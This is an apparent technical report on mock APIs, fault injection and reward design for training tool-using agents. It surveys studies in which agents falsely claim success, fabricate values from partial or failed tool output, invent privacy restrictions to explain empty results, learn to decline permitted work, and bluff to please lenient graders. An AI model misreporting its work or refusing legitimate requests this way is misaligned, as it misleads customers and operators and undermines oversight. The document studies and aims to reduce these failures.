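Checking permissions takes little computing time. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates τ²-bench's policies into logical rules and refuses calls that break them, including calls that lack required verification or consent. With 32 agents running at once, the median check took 0.19 milliseconds on the server. Writing the rules takes longer. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules and 583 lines of Lean to cover three domains, plus a manual review. Two of the rules were stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and 164 of the blocked calls broke no other rules.

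The checker's effect on task success depended on the content of its refusal messages. Average success was 72.7% without the checker and 68.9% when agents were told only that the call hadn't run. When the messages included the broken rule and a hint, success was 70.9%, which isn't significantly different from the rate without the checker.

The checker reduced success on legitimate tasks far more on DTap, a benchmark that tests agents against malicious instructions. It allowed agents to read the customer's own records and public data, but not to change anything. The success rate of attacks made directly through the agent's instructions fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. The checker enforced its permissions correctly, but they were too narrow for most of the legitimate tasks, which require the agent to change something. Success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5% overall, but stayed the same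 on the telecom tasks, which don't require changes.

If the environment refuses the only call that can complete a training task, every rollout earns 0 and the group gives GRPO no learning signal. If the agent instead earns some reward for declining politely, it learns to decline. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* reports a version of this problem, in which its model stopped making bookings that the rules allowed.

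The shop's session check has the same weakness. If the shop lets people order as guests, they have no account to sign in to, so the mock refuses all their refunds with "customer not signed in", and the agent learns to turn guests away. The fix is to add a second way to sign in, such as the order number plus the email address on the receipt, if the real shop accepts that.

*Avalon-M1*'s developers found that their safeguards had blocked honest programs, and they now test new safeguards on rollouts. Runtime warnings go into the log but don't affect the grade. A block applies only after a second measurement, and the environment checks again at every call, so one mistaken block doesn't spoil the rest of the rollout. The developers are just as wary of false zeros, because training treats them as real results and makes the model less likely to repeat the honest work that came before them.

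## Agents that assume a tool call succeeded

Every call to the one-line refund stub succeeds, so an agent that ignores the response does as well as one that reads it. If training on such stubs makes ignoring responses a habit, trained agents should tend to report successes that never happened. In 2026 several researchers measured how often agents do this, mostly without knowing what the agents had been trained on.

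### One refund, three bad responses

Ana paid 40 for order A17 and wants a full refund. The agent calls `refund_order`, which normally returns a status, the amount and a reference number, but this time something goes wrong with the response. The agent may then reply to Ana with a false success (claiming the task is done when the recorded state shows it isn't), a fabrication (stating a specific result that its tools didn't supply) or an honest failure (saying what it couldn't do or find out).

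| What went wrong | False success | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost: the connection drops before the service books anything | "I've refunded your 40." | "The money will arrive on Tuesday." | "I got no answer, so I don't know yet whether the refund went through." |
| Truncated: the service books the refund, but the response stops before the reference number | Impossible, because the refund is real | "Your reference is RF-2210." | "The refund went through, but I didn't receive a reference number." |
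| Refused: the order isn't marked as delivered | "I've refunded your 40." | "The service approved 20 of the 40." | "The service refused, because it has no record of the delivery." |

A reply can be both a false success and a fabrication, for example if the agent invents a reference number for a refund that the service refused. An unfounded claim of success can also be true by luck. If the connection drops just after the service books the refund, "I've refunded your 40" is correct, and a grader that compares databases would pass it.

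An agent has three ways to avoid assuming success. It can compare the response with the tool's contract, which catches the refusal and the missing reference number. It can look up the order before any retry, which shows whether the call worked when the response was lost. If it can't check, it can tell Ana that it doesn't know whether the call succeeded.

Reading a tool's response doesn't help when the response is false, like MedAgentBench's message about writes that never happened. Looking up the order to check takes an extra turn. Admitting uncertainty doesn't require one, but most graders don't reward it.

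Agents also claim success when they have evidence that they failed. *RUIBench* (2026) tests agents on robot tasks. Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9%. The agents made most of these claims without looking again. A fresh judge that saw only the final images the agents had already received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Telling the agents which actions had failed helped only slightly, because the task can fail even when every action succeeds.

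An agent may also act on a claim it hasn't checked. In one case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent said it could see a reservation page, but it had not taken the snapshot that would have shown it the page. It then created two real calendar events with a reservation number, flight times and the status "confirmed".

### Comparing claims with recorded state

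In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) collected 9,876 published τ²-bench rollouts from eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The grader had marked 1,730 of them as failures. Advani sorted these by their closing messages, using one list of phrases that claim completion ("successfully", "has been") and another of phrases that admit failure or hand the user over ("I cannot", "transferring you to a human"). A message that matched only the first list counted as a false success, and one that matched only the second counted as an honest failure.

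| τ²-bench domain | Failed rollouts | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

There were 616 false successes, about 6% of all rollouts. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before it acts. In its false successes, the Qwen model tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

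The labels are less precise than the phrase "recorded state" suggests, because the grader gives one verdict on the whole task. An agent that refunds the headphones but doesn't exchange the charger fails, and if it closes with "your refund has been processed", the phrase list counts that true statement as a false success. A hand check confirmed 92 of 100 sampled false successes, but the annotators classified the closing behaviour and did not check each claim against the database. Some of the official verdicts may also be wrong, as Vaghasiya and colleagues' review suggests.

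The rate may be low in telecom because customers operate their own phones and can tell the agent that the problem persists. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, since it rests on one domain with 15 false successes.

In AppWorld, a set of tasks in imitation email, shopping and payment apps, an agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret its prose. Separate tests check what it changed. Agents reported success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed attempts that had an explicit status. Most of these agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Agents that falsely reported success had typically read a lot of data and changed little, while those that reported failure had typically tried the same change several times.

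The 75.8% figure excludes two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" all 2,602 times they finished. Their claims therefore carried no information about whether they had completed the task.

Advani injected no faults in either benchmark. The tools mostly worked, and the agents had picked the wrong item, missed a step or never made the call. These results show that agents overstate what they have done, but not how they react when a tool fails.

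### Incomplete data that looks complete

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested agents with tools that were deliberately made to fail. Their testbed, RetryRealistic, gives an agent real files, small databases, a local web server and a command line, along with 30 multi-step tasks that have known answers. In each faulted run, one of nine kinds of fault affects the first call that matches a chosen target. Every task also has another way to reach the answer. Four agents completed 525 faulted runs each, or 2,100 in total.

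| Agent | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |
| All | 17.3% | 45.6% | 37.1% |

The last column makes the agents look better than they are, because it includes runs that produced no answer. Of the two best agents, Haiku finds the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricates more than three times as often, so a score for task success would hide most of the difference between them.

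Fabrication was most common when a tool returned partial data, at 38.3%. The rate was 15.3% when the operating system denied access to a file and 13.2% when a service required a sign-in. In one run, a read returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00" when the true total was 48,750. The agent did add up the rows it had, but its claim that these were all the rows did not come from any tool.

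In the mechanism Kaynar and colleagues call silent ingestion, an agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first receives it and bases its answer on that data. They tested this by keeping the point of failure fixed and changing only what the tool returned. Fabrication occurred in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, about 20% when it returned an empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial.

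Fabrication doesn't seem to result from the pressure of repeated failed retries, an explanation they also considered. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs and failed honestly in 82.2%, while those that repeated it once or not at all fabricated in 20.7%. But the comparison partly reflects the type of fault, because partial data never visibly fails, so those runs are always counted in the group with few retries. The comparison also doesn't show that retrying helps. In this testbed, asking again for partial data returns the same partial data, so an agent has to notice the gap and look elsewhere.

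In 84 of the 307 runs where the partial-data fault fired, it changed nothing because the response contained nothing to cut. The rate for data that was actually incomplete is therefore probably higher than the paper's 38.3%. The paper also claims that the type of fault matters more than the model, but both effects are small. Fault type accounts for 6.1% of the variance in fabrication, and the model accounts for 3.8%.

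### Whether the response declares the failure

A partial result usually arrives with a success status. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested how much that status matters. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values, such as an account balance, from fictional internal systems and forced it to call the right tool. The tool returned something useless every time the model called it. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value the tool hadn't supplied or gave a false reason for declining.

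The main results cover 688 questions, 86 for each kind of failure, with the model prompted to base its answer on the tool's output.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date information | ok | 18.6% |
| A response without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
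| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

Overall, 14.10% of responses were dishonest, and all of them followed a failure that the tool hadn't reported. Three other models also fabricated values, more often under this prompt than under a neutral one.

"Dishonest" is a strong word for some of these responses. The study counts "your balance is [REDACTED]" as a fabrication because the model passes on a placeholder as an answer. But the customer can see that something is wrong with that reply, whereas a made-up balance of 4,182.30 looks real. The two kinds of failure with the highest rates are those that leave the model a placeholder or gibberish to repeat, and the published rates don't separate repeating that text from inventing an answer.

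The two studies found very different rates of fabrication on truncated data because they truncated it differently. Sethi and colleagues, who found a rate of 3.5%, cut the response off before the requested value, so the model had nothing to report. Kaynar and colleagues, who found 38.3%, removed some of the rows and left a shorter table from which an agent can still compute a plausible total. For a mock that imitates truncation, the second kind is clearly more dangerous to leave out.

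They also differ on declared failures. One found no dishonesty after a timeout, but in RetryRealistic a timeout led to fabrication in 14.7% of runs. The RetryRealistic tasks had several steps and an alternative route to the answer, which gave agents more chances to go wrong after the error, and any wrong final answer counted as fabrication. A declared failure makes an honest report much more likely but doesn't guarantee one in longer tasks.

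When a tool returns nothing useful, agents occasionally refuse the request and invent a reason. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, gave four models tools that returned a success code with an empty, null, malformed or nearly empty result. With a neutral prompt, only one of 396 valid responses blamed a restriction that didn't exist. When Singh added a line about protecting privacy and confidential information, the number rose to 15 of 380, nine of which concerned medical records. One model told a user that it couldn't show a patient's allergies because of "privacy and security protocols", although the tool had returned nothing useful. The effect is rare, but it can hide a broken service from operators because the agent appears to be following its privacy rules.

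The same study reports a fabrication rate of 56.6%, but this figure is unreliable because it counts "no transactions found" as a fabrication even when the tool returned success and an empty list, which is how a working service reports that there are no transactions. The customers were also all fictional, so the statement could not be true or false.

On live services, an agent's answer can be true or false. *SilentProbe* (2026) ran agents against production APIs, and 94 of 192 attempts ended on a response with no rows. Agents wrongly reported that nothing existed in 41% of those cases (28% without any hedging) and supplied a figure from memory in 12%. In 11 of the 94, agents retried with other search terms, but none recovered a result. They replaced "information security" with "cybersecurity" and "infosec", guessing at terms the service never showed them. A list of accepted terms would probably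 have fixed this, though more retries would not have.

### What reduces false claims

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt, which most agents apparently lack. Sethi and colleagues audited the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents and found no instructions for handling tool failures. They then added an instruction to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before every answer, with a short list of what counts as failed. Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Telling the model to verify the tool's output, without giving it a failure status to declare, left the rate at 4.51% or 6.54% depending on the wording.

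The size of the drop suggests that the model could usually recognise a useless response but lacked an approved way to report it. But the test was favourable, because the added text mentions errors, empty results, nulls, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape, which are close to the full set of faults in the benchmark. Every item was also a failure, so a model that always wrote `FAILED` would have scored perfectly. In the study, over 99% of `FAILED` flags came with an honest report, but there were no good responses on which to measure false alarms. In a shop, an agent that wrongly flags a successful refund as failed may issue it twice.

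Kaynar and colleagues tried a plainer instruction to report missing data and never make up a value. They also built a monitor. A stronger model watches for problems once an error has appeared, and a series of checks examines the final answer. Code first extracts the main values from the answer and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool's output. It also recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent received. A language model then checks whether the agent has answered a different question. The agent may revise a rejected answer once.

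| RetryRealistic, all faulted runs | Correct | Fabricated | Fabricated on partial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Honesty instruction | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Monitor without the final language-model check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |

Putting most of these checks in code was a good decision. An early version asked the monitoring model whether an answer was fabricated, and its 118 rejections included 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. The finished monitor still needs many calls to a stronger model, an average of 6.4 per run for supervision alone. It also lowered Haiku's share of correct answers by 5.7 points.

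The right-hand column shows the limit of both approaches. An instruction not to invent anything doesn't help an agent that treats its data as complete. The code checks also fail, because a total computed from half a table matches that half. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, because the supervision starts only after an error.

Reasoning before acting gives some protection against fabrication. When Kaynar and colleagues had the agents act without writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and to 52% on partial data, while the share of correct answers stayed the same.

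For partial data, changing the tool is more promising. If a search returned "rows 1 to 1,000 of 3,412", the agent could at least see that rows were missing. Sethi and colleagues suggest converting silent failures into declared ones before the response reaches the model, but they haven't tested this. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, the audit of ToolUniverse, similarly recommends that wrappers pass a tool's known limits on to the agent. Neither proposal helps if the wrapper can't detect that the service has left something out.

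Operators can also screen finished conversations for false successes. Advani trained a simple classifier on the words in the conversations and had it flag the most suspicious 10%. It caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. The best language-model judge caught 13% at the same flag rate. The classifier did much worse when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, so each new domain would need its own labelled examples. If an operator can query the database directly, it is better to check the agent's claim against the record.

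### Does this come from training on permissive mocks?

The results on undeclared failures are what you would expect from agents trained against stubs. If a "success" status during training always meant that the call had worked, an agent had no reason to check the rest of the response.

The results on declared failures fit less well. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported every server error and timeout honestly, though an agent that never met an error in training should handle errors badly. Perhaps its training included failing tools, or perhaps it learned about error messages from ordinary text. (An agent that reports an error honestly may still fail to recover from it. In RetryRealistic, agents that ran into a denied file found the correct answer only 6.6% of the time.) So if permissive mocks did contribute, these studies suggest they did so more through false success signals than through missing errors.

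Another possible explanation is that undeclared failures are harder to notice. A person who receives half a sales table without any warning will also add up the wrong total. To attribute the mistake to training, researchers would need the same model's results from before it trained on tools, and none of these studies has them. Developers mostly don't disclose their training environments, so outsiders can't sort the tested models by how strict their mocks were.

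The grader could also produce this behaviour, even with perfectly strict tools. Advani asked five language models to judge whether τ²-bench agents had completed their tasks. The best judge had an area under the ROC curve of 0.64 for telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. Advani then took honest failures and had the closing messages rewritten to claim success, without changing the tool calls. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45. An agent trained against such a judge would sometimes be rewarded for claiming success on tasks it had failed.

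Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, analysed a closely related incentive. Suppose an unchecked claim always earns a reward of $b$, while an honest attempt earns $r$ only when a checker accepts it, which happens with probability $p$. Under GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, their baseline prediction is that honesty survives when

$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1.$$

If a careless judge gives full marks to any confident claim, and honest work earns the same marks 70% of the time, the ratio of honest reward to bluffing reward is 0.7, so bluffing earns more. In experiments with small models on logic, code and school mathematics, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in near-total bluffing. Runs well below 1 usually did, while some just below 1 recovered because the model got better at honest attempts in time. The experiments didn't involve failing tools, but they show that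 a reward can teach bluffing without a permissive mock. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, makes the same argument about graders that reward plausible answers.

A grader that checks the database wouldn't reward an agent for falsely claiming success, but it may not discourage the claim either. If a customer was owed a refund and didn't get one, τ²-bench gives 0 whether the agent admits this or claims otherwise. Most of the rollouts that do earn reward end with the agent announcing that the job is done, and training reinforces the announcement along with the work. Nobody has isolated this effect, but if it exists, training with a strict mock API would produce it too.

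Training a model to reason may be another cause. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models invent a tool, or a tool's output, when the tool they need doesn't exist. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on tool tasks in two ways that differed only in whether the model had to write out its reasoning first.

| | Invented a missing tool | Reward on the training tasks |
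|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 0.45 |

Both versions used the same tools, so the tools alone can't explain the gap. Yin and colleagues attribute it to the reasoning, but the model that reasoned also learned far more, so some of the gap may reflect how much training changed it. Their more telling experiment trained on school mathematics without tools, and invented tool calls still became more common as training went on. This is compatible with the finding that reasoning reduced fabrication in RetryRealistic, because the researchers there switched off reasoning in already trained models and didn't change the training.

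Some false claims may not reflect any belief about the task. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that move around simulated spaces, found that some reported success after making no progress. These agents may have misjudged the situation, or they may have reported success as their default way to stop, and their behaviour alone doesn't show which. The two AppWorld designs that never wrote "fail" look like the second case.

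Yin and colleagues saved the model every 100 training steps and tested each copy to see how the habit grew, which the studies of failing tools did not do. The missing comparison of lenient and strict mocks could use the same procedure, testing each copy with the useless responses from Sethi and colleagues' study.

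## Modelling timeouts, rate limits, authorization errors and partial failures

A real service sometimes fails on valid calls too, so the developer needs to add faults even to a strict mock. For each fault, the developer has to decide what the agent sees, how long the fault lasts, and whether the refund goes through anyway. Several published fault injectors leave out the faults that cost the shop money, which are timeouts that hide a completed refund.

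### What each fault looks like

| Fault | What the service does | What the agent sees | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Books the refund, fails to book it, or is still working on it | No response within the time limit | Find out whether the refund exists before trying again |
| Rate limit | Refuses the call because too many came before it | 429, often with a `Retry-After` header that gives the seconds to wait | Wait that long, then repeat the call |
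| Not signed in | Refuses because it doesn't know who is calling | 401 | Sign in again, then repeat the call |
| Not allowed | Knows who is calling and refuses | 403 | Stop, and tell the customer or a colleague |
| Server error | Crashes, before or after booking the refund | 500 | Treat it like a timeout |
| Outage | Turns every call away for a while | 503 | Wait, try a few more times, then report the problem |
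| Truncated data | Returns the first 1,000 of 3,412 orders | A normal list, perhaps with a total | Ask for the rest, or admit that the list is incomplete |
| Half-finished batch | Refunds five of ten orders, then stops | A timeout or error for the whole batch | Look up all ten and send only the missing five |
| Stale data | Answers from an old copy of the order table | A normal record that lacks a recent refund | Check the record's date, or wait and read again |
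| Changed schema | Expects `amount_cents` where it used to accept `amount` | 400, with the name of the bad field | Correct the field and the units, then resend |

A mock should produce 429s by counting requests, not at random. In ClawEnvKit, a quarter of calls return a 429 or a 500. If these errors are independent, an agent that retries immediately should succeed about three times in four, so it has no reason to wait. When the mock counts requests, an immediate retry fails until the limit resets. The agent also needs a way to wait. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) describes Limbo, a sandbox of six simulated services with a tool that advances a virtual clock, so a long wait in the rollout takes no real time.

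A mock API should keep returning a 401 until the agent signs in, and a 403 whatever the agent does. If a plain retry clears either error, the agent learns to keep resending the request.

A 500 error is easy to misread because it looks like the service refused the request. Li tested cases where the service completed the action and then returned a 500. Six frontier models repeated the action in 8% of those episodes, compared with 0.5% when the action succeeded but the call timed out.

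Agents recover better when they match their response to the type of fault, at least under controlled conditions. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) injected faults into 100 tasks with simple, deterministic tools. With one recovery attempt, a system that matched its response to the fault completed 94.0% of tasks, compared with 88.2% for one that made a new plan and 85.3% for one that only retried. The comparison somewhat favours the matching system, because its designers also chose the faults.

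### Persistence, visibility and effect

The same faults can be classified by three properties:

| Fault | Persistence | Visibility | Did the action take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Usually transient | Explicit | Unknown |
| 429 | Transient if the agent waits | Explicit | No |
| 401 | Persistent until the agent signs in | Explicit | No |
| 403 | Persistent | Explicit | No |
| 500 | Either | Explicit | Unknown |
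| 503 | Lasts as long as the outage | Explicit | Usually not |
| Truncated data | Usually persistent | Often silent | Not applicable to a lookup |
| Half-finished batch | Either | Usually explicit | In part |
| Stale data | Transient | Silent | Not applicable, but it can hide an earlier effect |
| Changed schema | Persistent | Explicit in requests, often silent in responses | No, if the service rejects the call |

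A retry can work only if the fault is temporary, and the agent has no reason to retry if the fault is silent. Silent faults are also where agents fabricate most. Whether a retry is safe depends on whether the original action took effect.

### The refund that goes through twice

Ana paid 40 for order A17 and wants 10 back because a part was missing. The agent calls `refund_order` and the service records the refund, but then the connection drops and the agent sees only a timeout. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) breaks this fault into five events: the service accepts the request, starts work, commits the effect and generates a response, and the response never arrives.

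If the agent retries blindly, Ana gets 20. (Had she asked for the full 40, the limit on refunds would have blocked the second payment. The agent would then have read "amount exceeds the sum paid" and might have told her that the refund failed.)

Suppose this happens on 5% of refund calls and the agent retries until it gets a response. In 1,000 tasks, 50 customers receive a second refund. The second response also goes missing in 5% of those cases, which adds 2.5 more refunds, and so on:

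$$1000 \times (0.05 + 0.05^2 + 0.05^3 + \dots) = 1000 \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 53.$$

Never retrying would avoid these 53 extra refunds, but it would leave some customers unpaid, because other timeouts happen before the service has done anything. How many refunds Ana gets depends on both the agent's choice and the state of the service, which the timeout doesn't reveal:

| After the timeout, the agent | Nothing booked | Booked, response lost | Still in progress |
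|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the call again | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Looks up the order and resends if there is no refund | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Resends with the same idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives up | 0 | 1 | 1 |

(An idempotency key is a label on a request that makes repeats harmless.)

If a mock's timeouts always leave the order table unchanged, only the "nothing booked" column applies, and every way of resending gives one refund. The blind retry also takes one turn fewer than doing the lookup first. If there is any penalty per turn, training on this mock favours blind retries, just as training on the one-line stub favoured guessed order numbers.

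Several fault injectors simulate a timeout without letting the tool run. The published algorithm in *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a benchmark of agents under stress, returns an error without running the tool. *Chaos Testing*, a feature of the Strands Agents framework, cancels the call. By contrast, *Atomix* (2026), a system for making tool use transactional, tests its unprotected baseline with lost responses, where the tool may already have acted when the caller sees an error.

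The missing case takes only two more lines of code:

```python
def call_with_fault(tool, arguments, fault):
    if fault == "timeout_before":
        return {"status": "error", "message": "timeout"}
    reply = tool(**arguments)
    if fault == "timeout_after":
        return {"status": "error", "message": "timeout"}
    return reply
```

The two timeouts must look identical, or the agent can learn to tell them apart by their wording. Li made the responses match byte for byte and advanced the virtual clock by the same amount after both.

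The developer also has to choose what share of timeouts occur when the refund has in fact been booked. If a lookup lowers the reward by 0.05 and a duplicate refund earns 0, checking raises the average reward once that share exceeds 5%. Ordinary GRPO would again need a share above half to favor checking, if all attempts at a task face the same fault. In either case the grader has to detect the second refund, and a grader that reads only the success message would miss it.

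### What agents do when a response goes missing

Li ran nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on workflows such as billing customers and announcing software releases. Code graded each episode from a complete record of what the services had done. When a response was lost after the service had acted, the six frontier models repeated the action in only 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked first whether it had gone through. Two weaker models repeated it in 18%.

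The instructions ended by asking the models to perform every action exactly once, which helped somewhat. When Li removed that sentence for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a lookup can resolve. Most of the increase came from the weaker models.

Checking for an existing record before resending doesn't work when the original request is still in progress, because there is no record to find yet. The frontier models duplicated the action in 56% of these episodes. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still created a duplicate. Almost all of them had waited out the documented delay for new records to become visible, but an agent can't tell from that delay when the original request will finish.

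Li proves that lookups alone can't solve this problem. If the original request never ran, the agent must resend it at some point to complete the task. But a slow enough original looks the same until the agent resends, and then takes effect as well. Waiting works if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When requests always finished within 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave exactly one effect in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave exactly one effect in only 84% of episodes.

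Agents duplicated 13% of writes that had no lookup tool, compared with about 30% of non-repeatable writes that had one, because without a lookup tool they usually asked a human operator. The simulated operator always knew the answer, but a real one may not.

In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. If the task was to pay Ana once, each of those reports is a false success, and Ana is unlikely to point out the extra payment.

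### How an idempotency key prevents the second refund

The agent, or the software around it, creates a key for each intended action and sends it with every attempt. The service stores the key with its response, and answers any repeat with the stored response:

```python
def refund_order(session, order_id, amount, reason, key):
    request = (session.customer_id, order_id, amount, reason)
    if key in log:
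        old_request, old_reply = log[key]
        if request != old_request:
            return {"status": "error", "message": "key used for another request"}
        return old_reply
    reply = book_refund(session, order_id, amount, reason)
    log[key] = (request, reply)
    return reply
```

When the agent resends Ana's refund with the same key, it gets the original confirmation and no more money moves. The comparison of the two requests follows the payment company Stripe, which rejects a key that comes back with different parameters. This can trip up a language model. If the agent words the reason as "missing part" the first time and "part missing" the second, the service refuses the retry. (A production service would also have to handle two copies that arrive at the same moment, which this code doesn't.)

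Li compared the original services, where only billing and one social network accepted keys, with versions where every write that could create a duplicate accepted one. The table gives the share of episodes with a duplicate, averaged over four models:

| Fault | Original services | Keys available everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Response lost | 9% | 4% |
| 500 after the action succeeded | 21% | 6% |
| Request still in progress | 61% | 9% |
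| Half-finished batch | 25% | 0% |
| Network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Agents used the keys without prompting in 98% of episodes. In the tests with requests still in progress, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

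Software can generate the keys instead. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes each one from the agent's identity, the action type, the arguments and a rounded timestamp. This is convenient, but a retry just after the rounded timestamp changes gets a new key, and two genuine refunds of 10 within the same period get the same key. Storing one key per intended action avoids both problems.

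A misleading label can also keep an agent from using the right key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave OpenAI models a timed-out call, its valid key and a second key that offered no protection. GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the second key a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models always chose correctly.

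Liu and colleagues score whether a retry was justified as well as how it turned out. A retry counts as justified if a valid key protects it, or if the evidence shows that the original request ended without effect and can't take effect later. With the "Candidate" wording, 41 simulated outcomes had exactly one effect and a recovery marked as complete, but 11 of them came from unjustified retries that happened to be harmless. A grader that checks only the final database rewards those 11 as well.

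The mock should offer idempotency keys only if the real service does. An agent that has always been protected from duplicates in training may retry freely on a service without that protection. The developer also has to reproduce any automatic retries that the client software makes. In Li's tests, software that silently retried failed calls reduced the share of episodes with exactly the right effects from 72% to 50%, because it created duplicates before the agent saw anything.

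### A formal model of a fault

Gupta defines a fault as three things:

$$F = (p, \text{effect}, \text{recovery}),$$

where $p$ is the probability of injecting it, "effect" is the changed response, and "recovery" records whether a retry can succeed. A profile combines several faults at an overall intensity $\lambda$:

$$\Lambda(\lambda) = \{(F_i, p_i(\lambda))\}, \qquad \sum_i p_i(\lambda) \approx \lambda.$$

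In the medium profile, 17.5% of calls fail. Timeouts and rate limits each make up 25% of the faults, partial responses 20%, and changed schemas and stale data 15% each.

The definition covers persistence and visibility but not whether the action happened. The two timeouts in the code above have the same probability and response, and they don't differ in whether a retry can succeed. But retrying without checking whether the refund went through is harmless after one and pays Ana twice after the other. A mock for refunds needs a fourth element that records whether the service did all, part or none of the work, or will do it later.

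*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of interfaces between agents and computer networks, injects faults into the simulated network, below the agent's tools, and lets half-applied changes and duplicates result from them. This is more realistic but requires a mock with enough internal detail to fail partway through an operation.

### Choosing how often and when calls fail

If each call fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one fault in $n$ calls is $1-(1-p)^n$. A small rate per call can therefore affect most long tasks:

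| Failure rate per call | Two-call task | Twelve-call task |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 11% |
| 5% | 10% | 46% |
| 10% | 19% | 72% |

A fault rate per call is realistic, but it exposes careful agents to more faults because they make more calls. A developer can instead set a rate per task and attach one fault to a particular call. Li, for example, attaches it to the *n*-th call that matches a chosen action, so every agent that reaches that call gets the same fault. But if the mock never injects more than one fault per task, the agent may learn that everything works after the first failure.

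**Seeds.** A random seed makes a fault schedule repeatable. All eight attempts in a GRPO group should share it, or an attempt may earn a higher reward only because its calls happened to work. One seeded stream of random numbers isn't enough, because an agent that makes an extra lookup uses up a number and shifts the outcome of every later call. A developer can avoid this by computing each outcome from the task, the tool and the number of calls to that tool so far:

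```python
def has_fault(task_seed, tool, call_number, rate=0.05):
    return random.Random(f"{task_seed}/{tool}/{call_number}").random() < rate
```

The seed should change when the task comes up again in training. Otherwise the agent could memorise which calls fail.

With a failure rate of 25%, three attempts at the same call all fail about 1.6% of the time. In a task with eight necessary calls, the chance that at least one of them fails three times in a row is about 12%. A cap of two consecutive failures keeps the task solvable for an agent that keeps retrying, but if the cap applies to every fault, the agent learns that a third attempt always works. The mock therefore also needs some permanent faults, and the agent needs to be rewarded for reporting them honestly.

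Real failures often come in clusters, because a service that is down rejects every call. In a simple model, the service switches between working and failing. If $a$ is the chance that an outage begins at each call and $d$ is the chance that it ends, the service fails on a share $a/(a+d)$ of calls in the long run. With $a = 1.3\%$ and $d = 25\%$, that share is 5% and the average outage lasts four calls. Only 18% of twelve-call tasks then have a fault, compared with 46% when failures are independent, but the affected tasks average more than three faults each instead of 1.3. An agent trained only on independent faults would rarely see several retries fail in a row.

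The log should record which faults actually fired, because an agent can otherwise look robust just by never calling the faulty tool.

### What two fault-injection studies measured

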